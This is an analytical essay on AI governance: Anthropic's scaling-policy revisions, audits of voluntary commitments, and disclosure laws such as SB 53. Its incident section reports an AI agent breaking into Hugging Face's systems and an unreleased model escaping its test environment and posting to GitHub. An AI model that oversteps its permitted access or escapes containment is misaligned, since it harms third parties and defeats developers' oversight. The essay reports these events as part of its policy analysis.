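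The experimental results should not be put straight into the formula, because the 15-point drop in Hagmann's first experiment was in the share of people who supported a tax, while *q* is the chance that a legislature passes a law. If 78% of voters support mandatory AI standards and a weak law turned 15% of all voters against them, 63% would still be in favour, and legislators might not notice the difference. In an evenly split referendum, even the smaller drops that Sparkman and colleagues measured could decide the result. A weak law's effect on the time and attention of a few committee chairs may matter more than its effect on public support.

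One can still make a decision when the evidence is inconclusive. The average risk is linear in *q*, so only the average of one's estimates of *q* matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the weak measure has no effect on the strong one, a 25% chance that it raises the strong measure's chances by ten points, and a 25% chance that it lowers them by ten. The average effect is zero, so the weak measure reduces the average risk by 0.7 points, the same as if this person were sure it had no effect on the strong one. Rejecting the weak measure in the original example requires expecting it to lower the strong measure's chances by more than five points on average. Such a drop is possible given the experiments, but they do not show that it is likely, and the foot-in-the-door and plastic bag studies give some reason to expect a gain.

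The calculation so far assumes that supporting the weak measure takes no effort away from the strong one. If supporters could campaign for the strong measure instead, they would have to raise its chance of passing from 30% to about 34.7% to do as much good as securing the weak one. A group with good access to the legislators who will decide on the strong bill might manage that, and Dickens's preference would then be right for it. A group whose only realistic choice is whether to sign a letter supporting the weak bill would give up almost nothing by signing.

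Timing can change the answer more than any of this. Suppose that over ten years, risk grows by 2 points a year with no measure, 1.9 with the weak one and 0.5 with the strong one, and that the strong measure is certain to arrive after three years unless something delays it. The weak measure reduces risk by 0.3 points over those three years, but each year of delay to the strong measure adds 1.4 points. The weak measure is therefore worth having only if it delays the strong one by less than about eleven weeks. If passing it led a legislature to delay the strong measure by a year, the added risk would be more than four times the earlier reduction.

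## Have companies' voluntary safety commitments worked as first steps?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. That year, people who feared an AI catastrophe argued about whether such policies would bring strict laws sooner or delay them. Both sides predicted what companies and legislators would do, and we can now check some of those predictions.

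### How a scaling policy works

Like other safety frameworks, a scaling policy ties safeguards to dangerous abilities. The company regularly tests its models against a threshold for each ability. If a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to stop training or releasing more capable models until they are.

The tests are useful only if they warn the company before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for new tests whenever effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. It also used a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would stay below the danger threshold even with six times the computing power, the company could train one with four times as much and test again before reaching the threshold.

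Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the chatbots of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic wrote in the original policy that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

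### What supporters and critics expected

Supporters expected the policies to change companies' behaviour. Staff who wanted to launch a model would have to finish its safeguards first, and outsiders would have a written plan to criticise. One supporter, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, considered it a better-designed pause. He argued that anyone who calls for a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and so should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. He also thought companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, because they would be giving up future profits rather than present ones.

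Supporters also predicted that other companies would copy Anthropic and that governments would then make the policies compulsory. When 80% of an industry follows a standard and the rest ignore it, legislators are good at dealing with the problem, because the obvious solution is to make the standard compulsory. Hardly any supporters thought that voluntary policies would be enough. One of the most prominent estimated that very good policies could cut the risk about tenfold, but said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

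Some critics compared the policies with risk management in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators start with a limit on risk, requiring designs under which serious damage to a reactor's core would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers then estimate a design's risk and revise the design until it meets the limit. Anthropic's policy started with a model's abilities and set no acceptable probability of disaster. It described some dangers as "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

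These critics also objected to what they called the white knight clause, which lets a company continue despite the danger if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. They argued that every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so a promise with this exception binds nobody. Anthropic's first policy had only a weak version of the clause. The critics expected companies to adopt lenient policies unless governments intervened. They also expected legislators to write lenient policies into law, because legislators would struggle to tell them from strict ones.

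Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, made a different objection in 2023. They said people kept telling them a halt was unnecessary because there was now an acceptable way to continue. They complained that Amodei had used the policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also accused many supporters of lying by publicly endorsing something weaker while privately believing a halt would be best.

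A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more likely to pass. This is a good answer to the charge of lying, at least for people who are open about preferring $20. Some supporters of scaling policies did say publicly that a well-enforced global pause would be safer. But an honest compromise can still make a stronger demand look unreasonable, and the reply doesn't address that political effect.

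*What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from 2023, contains one of the few numerical predictions. One participant compared the undefined ASL-4 to an IOU. The other gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would set out tests and safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided that no model needed ASL-3 before then. The first roughly agreed but worried about the other 40%, in which case Anthropic would have won the support of people concerned about safety with a promise it didn't keep.

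### The promises to the White House

The Biden administration obtained a broader set of promises in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, label AI-generated content and report on safety. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same subjects.

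Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into separate indicators for cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. A company scored one point for an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

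The 16 companies scored an average of 53% across the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

The last result may not mean that thieves could easily steal the most capable models. A zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and publishing the details of a security system can help an attacker. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect, and Apple signed less than six months before the study ended.

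A high score is also hard to interpret, because some of the promises were vague. One indicator, for example, was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, and that each company publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

The study measures how well companies complied, not whether they improved. OpenAI was already testing its models for dangerous abilities before it promised the White House that it would, so it probably earned some of its 25 points for things it would have done anyway. Measuring improvement would require scores from before July 2023, or a comparison with similar companies that did not sign.

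### The deadline set in Seoul

The governments that organised the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul obtained a promise that was easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define intolerable levels of risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those levels.

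By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. xAI, one of the twelve, released a draft just before the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for completing it, and finished it in August 2025. Mistral, the leading French developer, was among the eight that had not published one.

This result is mediocre by the compliance standard but looks better by the improvement standard. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit. These four companies might have written frameworks eventually without a deadline, but the timing strongly suggests that the deadline made a difference. This is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores provide, and it came from a promise that set a date and called for a public document.

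However, publishing a framework costs a company little, while keeping a promise not to develop a dangerous model could be extremely expensive. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented test of how long such a promise lasts.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every revision since 2023. Most revisions weakened some parts of the policy and strengthened others.

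| Date | Loosened or removed | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests fixed in advance gave way to a general case that a model is far from the threshold; the three-month testing interval became six | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
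| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review |
| April 2026 | | Power for an independent trust that oversees Anthropic to request outside reviews |
| July 2026 | Full risk reports for all staff with regular clearance; at least 200 employees still receive them | Duty to disclose when public reports have redactions |

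The March 2025 change removed the promise behind the IOU. Two months later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. The 60% forecast applied only if no model needed ASL-3 within two years, so strictly speaking nobody can score it. But in February 2026 Anthropic still described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined", so the outcome the sceptical participant feared did happen.

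The February 2026 revision was the most important. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy defined the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and tied them to a commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally.

Anthropic's promises to delay development now depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In other situations, it says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

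Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race. Suppose three rivals have highly capable models, and each independently has an even chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk. The chance that all three can do so is only one in eight. If every company adopted Anthropic's clause, they could all end up matching each other's strong safeguards, but they could also all keep weak ones while waiting for the others to act. A law or an agreement could move them from weak safeguards to strong ones, but the clause can't do that alone.

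Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. By the time slower studies in real laboratories ended, more powerful models had arrived. The second was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The think tank RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and expects achieving it would take help from national security agencies.

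The third reason is the most convincing, because a promise that nobody can keep will eventually be broken or rewritten. The first is weaker, because in standard risk management, not knowing whether a system is dangerous is a reason to restrict it. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, applying the stricter safeguards when it could not rule out the danger. Ambiguous tests mainly made it harder to persuade others, and did not prevent Anthropic from being careful.

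Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. That is possible, since in the four-developer example one company's caution was useless if the others responded by taking more risks. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it removed the promise because of a forecast about how its rivals would behave. Critics of the white knight clause had warned about this reasoning.

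In 2023, some of those critics had also suggested that companies publish their own promises separately from the rules the companies thought would be enough, and that they promise to follow stricter rules if their rivals did too. Anthropic's new policy has both features. It is more honest than the old policy about what a single company will do, although it commits Anthropic to less.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

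People had relied on the earlier promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about the change, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself this way, and had said they should hold it to that. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders considered the commitments broken, and that some concluded that no AI company's promises could be trusted.

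In its defence, Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, and it published the changes. No one has shown that it ever trained a model while a rule in force required it to pause. Whether the revision broke a promise depends on whether Anthropic had promised to pause or to follow whatever the current policy said. Employees seem to have described it as a promise to pause, though the document allowed the other reading.

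An invented example shows why such a promise is hard to keep without a penalty for breaking it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its policy will one day require a pause costing $1 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, so the promise is worthwhile if the gain in reputation is worth $200 million. Years later, the policy does require the pause, which now costs the full $1 billion. If breaking the promise would do only $300 million of damage to its reputation, the company saves $700 million by rewriting the policy. Supporters were right in 2023 that companies would find it easier to promise a future sacrifice, but for the same reason the promise was weak evidence of what they would do when the sacrifice was required.

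The new policy has already been tested on its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic defines this as an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

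A company that crosses the threshold must take steps such as having outsiders review its risk report. It does not automatically have to pause, because rivals are close behind and have not shown that their own risks are contained. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a six-week training delay at the end of November, but that was a separate voluntary decision.

Anthropic has delivered some of what it promised in place of the pause. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), with detailed arguments about the danger from its models and a section on the limits of those arguments. It also aimed to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. So a company can meet a nonbinding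 target, at least when the target requires research rather than giving up a product.

### Grading companies on their promises or on their safety

The White House study assessed whether companies had kept their commitments, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whether their safety practices are good enough. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published the index's latest edition in July 2026. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers.

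Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. In existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts but called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

OpenAI scored 83% in one assessment and a C in the other. The assessments cover different periods, since the White House study stopped at the end of 2024, but their results would probably differ even if they covered the same month. A company can keep nearly all its commitments to the White House and still be unprepared for superintelligence, because those commitments did not require it to be prepared.

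The difference between grading compliance and grading adequacy matters most when a company changes its promises. If it deletes a difficult commitment, an auditor who compares its conduct with its current policy has one less failure to look for, so the company's compliance can improve. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review of this kind, which examines procedures and not outcomes. Someone grading adequacy should notice the deletion, as the institute's reviewers did. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The Korean journalist 민 reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026) that all four had weakened or abandoned the red lines at which they had said they would stop development.

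Compliance scores can also discourage ambitious commitments. A company that delivers eight of ten promised safeguards scores 80%, while one that promises only two and delivers both scores 100%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because every company had signed the same eight commitments.

Adequacy grades depend on someone's judgment of what is adequate. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework did not suit a company that lets anyone download and modify its models. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low grades. Letter grades also make small differences look larger. Anthropic scored 2.66, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), just below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

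Averaging is a more serious problem for anyone concerned about catastrophe. If the six areas count equally, a company with a B in five of them and an F in existential safety would average 2.5, which is a C+, the best overall grade any company received. Under the full-solution standard, only the existential safety grade should count, because good reporting cannot compensate for losing control of a superintelligence.

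*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI, rather than the companies themselves, on matters such as whether an independent body can demand explanations and impose consequences. Rost considers the voluntary commitments of frontier developers the weakest design of the six, although they govern the most capable systems. He rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices and can withdraw a product from sale. Rost made all the ratings himself and warns that other analysts might disagree, but the two cases clearly differ in that a company can rewrite its own rules.

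### The chemical industry's experience

None of these assessments compares companies that made promises with similar companies that did not. Economists have made that comparison for the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes covering matters such as pollution, accidents and talking to neighbours. The association required its members to join the programme, but for many years they faced no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

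Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American plants must report their toxic chemical emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for the size of each plant and what it made. They found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to take part, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members.

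One explanation is that a programme without penalties attracts companies that need a better reputation. They benefit from the group's good name whether or not they change, and those that do change pay for it while sharing the credit. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the programme had not reduced pollution, using methods designed to account for the possibility that members were different from the start in ways that emissions data don't capture.

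Their work on accidents was more encouraging, because it found fewer at participating plants than they would otherwise have expected. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside. Sharing good practice may therefore help when companies already want to prevent a problem but don't know how. If the same is true of AI, voluntary commitments should work best against failures that embarrass a developer or drive away its customers, and worst against catastrophic risks, most of whose victims would have no connection with the company.

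Responsible Care is also evidence that weak programmes can grow stronger. In the 2000s the trade association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. That was more than a decade after the programme started, which would be a long time to wait in AI.

Researchers can't run the same test on AI companies, because only a few train frontier models and most of those have made some promise. Hundreds of chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care. Emissions are also easy to count, but nobody has a similar measure of how close a company has come to causing an AI catastrophe.

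### Which predictions came true?

| Prediction made in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies will copy Anthropic | At least twelve companies have published frameworks | Correct |
| The policies will make companies build better safeguards | Anthropic built filters against biological weapons to meet ASL-3, and some rivals built similar ones | Correct for some safeguards |
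| Governments will make the policies compulsory | Some laws require frameworks, but none requires a pause when safeguards are missing | Half correct |
| Companies will not keep demanding promises without government pressure | Four leading developers weakened their promises to stop | Mostly correct |
| Legislators will adopt the lenient version | The first American laws mainly require disclosure | Mostly correct |
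| The policies will make a halt look extreme | Campaigns for a halt continue, and nobody can observe 2026 without the policies | Untestable so far |
| Very good policies will cut the risk about tenfold | No company has adopted a policy that good, and nobody can measure the risk directly | Untestable so far |

Supporters were right about how the idea would spread. Within months of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. The laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice require the same kind of document that companies had been writing voluntarily, and the voluntary policies very likely influenced them. Anthropic also acted on its policy by activating ASL-3, and it has described the filters in detail, though the evidence on safeguards comes largely from its own account.

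But supporters had expected the pause, the most important part of the policies, to become law along with the rest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had built a durable replacement. To work as a first step, a voluntary commitment has to last until a law can replace it. The frameworks lasted long enough for some legislators to copy them, but Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional before any government made it binding.

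Supporters also hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic says this mostly did not happen, because the tests were ambiguous and governments did not respond. This is the clearest failure of the original plan, and it can be explained without the critics' arguments about dishonesty.

It is much harder to judge whether the policies delayed stricter laws. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on voluntary programmes give some reason to think they did. Company frameworks were common by 2025, yet states still passed laws that year. Congress did not, but it has also failed to regulate many technologies whose makers made no such commitments. Settling the question would require knowing what legislators would have done if Anthropic had never published its policy, and there is no similar country to use for comparison.

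The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence about whether the policies reduced the risk. In 2023 some critics estimated that a model at the ASL-3 level would have as much as a 5% chance per year of causing human extinction. Even if that were correct, humanity would have had about a 92% chance of surviving the nineteen months from May 2025, when Anthropic first applied ASL-3, to December 2026. If the true risk were only 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 99.8%. Survival was likely under both estimates, so it should barely change anyone's mind about which is right.

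Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, has proposed a test that does not require waiting for a disaster. Anthropic has published the rules it thinks the whole industry needs. If it does not follow them itself, at least while it is in the lead, he would conclude that its experiment in self-governance has largely failed. Outsiders could check much of this from Anthropic's risk reports and apply the same test to any other developer that publishes the rules it wants everyone to follow.

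## How should laws that mainly require disclosure be judged?

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its rules only while the company publishes those rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to require frontier developers to publish them. California enacted it after a much stronger bill failed.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping someone build a weapon that kills large numbers of people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

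Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also worried that the bill would hold back innovation.

Small models may be dangerous, but that is a reason to add a rule for them rather than to leave large models unregulated. Newsom's argument therefore works only if the public would have relaxed once the law passed and then lost interest in the rest of the problem. The carbon tax experiments suggest that this kind of crowding out is possible, but in those experiments, telling people plainly how little the weak policy did was enough to remove the effect. Newsom could have made such a statement while signing the bill.

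The blogger thezvi attacked this passage at the time, along with the idea of regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Once a company has released an unsafe system, thezvi argued, nobody can reliably enforce limits on what users do with it.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It leaves out small models, as SB 1047 did, but requires much less of the companies that train large ones. If narrow coverage creates false security, SB 53 should create it too.

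Newsom's defenders could answer that people are less likely to mistake a disclosure law for full protection. They could also say that the delay improved the law, because Newsom convened experts after the veto, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, used their recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Wiener's office, describes the approach as "trust, but verify". These are reasons to prefer a disclosure law, but they don't support the complaint that SB 1047 covered too few models. Under the break-even reasoning for weak and strong measures, rejecting a bill for being partial makes sense if passing it would have prevented a better one, but the law that followed was weaker.

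### What the three state laws require

When releasing a new model, every developer above SB 53's computing threshold must publish a report that covers such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also disclose the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

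Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they draw on national and international standards, and they must review it every year. The law lets them choose their own danger thresholds. However, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer can be liable for failing to comply with its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework.

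Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who report catastrophic risks can sue if their employer retaliates. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company that just qualifies as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

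Some of these provisions were stronger in earlier drafts. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the late changes, which included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million and requiring some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm.

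New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three laws as variations on one model, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only California's law was in force during 2026, so nearly all the evidence on how such laws work comes from there.

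### How publication is supposed to make AI safer

For a published document to make a model safer, someone outside the company has to read it and notice a problem. Then customers, investors, courts or legislators have to put pressure on the company, and the company has to change what it does. If publication, scrutiny, pressure and change each had a 70% chance of happening once the previous step had, all four would happen only 24% of the time. A company may also fix a fault because it would be embarrassed to publish it, but this is hard to observe because quiet fixes leave little for outsiders to find.

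Companies have published the required documents, but the law lets them choose which promises to include. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its responsible scaling policy as a voluntary document. Keeping the two separate lets a company experiment with ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. But the law may not enforce the most ambitious promises, because a company's lawyers have good reason to put only what it is certain to do into the document that carries penalties.

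Much of the most useful information never reaches the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are confidential. So are incident reports, which the state will release only as anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how many incidents companies reported in the law's first year.

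Public documents quickly drew scrutiny. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in violation of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the watchdog said the framework then required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI said those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

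This case shows that publication can give outsiders something definite to check. It also shows a weakness in fining companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves, because vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for the wording.

### The incident that the law may have missed

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, and that the agent also compromised a client of another technology firm. KQED reports that a day before this announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another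 unreleased model, which had escaped from an isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report either event. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and these events affected computer systems. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to produce. State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

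Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included dangerous autonomous behaviour that had not yet hurt anyone, and developers would have had 72 hours to report it. But a duty to report a breach would not have prevented it. SB 1047's safety plans and audits might have made OpenAI run the test more carefully, but nobody can check that stronger claim.

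Public pressure did follow. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for strengthening SB 53. Members of Congress introduced several bills within days. In August the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain documents that SB 53 didn't require the company to publish, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any law.

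These events are good evidence that disclosure can lead to scrutiny and pressure, but weaker evidence that disclosure laws do. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate an attack on its systems, and it published a technical timeline on 27 July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter secret for long. A fair test of the law would be an incident that harmed no outside company and that the developer would have preferred to hide but reported because the law required it. SB 53's definitions exclude many such incidents, and its confidentiality rules would keep most of the others from the public.

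Legislators also did not agree on how to fix the gap. A bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to slow down or stop. But the bill excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and other structured testing from its definition of an incident, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore miss a similar event.

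It is hardest to show that a disclosure law has changed what companies do. OpenAI paused the model that posted to GitHub, but a company has reasons to stop an escaped model even if no law requires it to publish anything. By the improvement standard, SB 53 has probably brought some benefit with little burden, because it gave the watchdog grounds for a complaint and gives employees protection they might otherwise lack. The events of 2026 don't show that it has made any particular model safer.

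### Amodei's case for disclosure first

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic had supported disclosure laws that he considered insufficient. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company expected that AI would become able to help with biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Binding rules written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Most legislators were also unwilling to pass anything stronger.

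Disclosure was meant to solve both problems. Companies would reveal what their tests found, and legislators could later use that evidence to write precise rules. Amodei therefore judged the laws by the trajectory standard. By June 2026, he thought the evidence was available and wanted binding tests, though he worried that governments were already at least a year behind.

His best example of that evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws alarmed governments and banks in the spring of 2026. The example supports his view that evidence can persuade politicians. But Anthropic announced the model's abilities itself, so the example doesn't show that politicians needed SB 53 to get the evidence. A disclosure law matters more when a company would rather not announce alarming results.

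Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, rejects waiting for clearer evidence. He told Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before deciding how to respond. Amodei himself mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is as much a reason to act early as to wait, and it can't settle how long to gather information.

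The European Union tried to avoid the choice by combining a general binding duty with details that can change. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, test and secure the models, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and is easier to revise than the Act.

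Fines under these provisions can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €5 billion in revenue could owe €150 million. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California requires companies to publish reports on their websites, while the European Union has them report to regulators. Regulators can demand secrets that would be dangerous to publish, but watchdog groups cannot check reports that only regulators receive.

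Europe's rules have not been in force long enough to prove Amodei wrong. The European Commission could fine companies that make general-purpose models only from August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, but not those for general-purpose models. The European design does show that, instead of requiring disclosure or a detailed list of tests, legislators could require companies to control the risk and let experts update the methods.

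### Do light rules hurt small companies?

Even a disclosure rule costs money, because someone has to write the documents and lawyers have to check them. This work takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Matt Schruers, the trade association head who wants a single national standard, told the panel in Keith's report that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some to leave difficult states.

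The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting small developers. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million if an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and works at 40% of its top speed. A startup that can afford such a run can also afford to report on the resulting model. But the run will cost less as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies.

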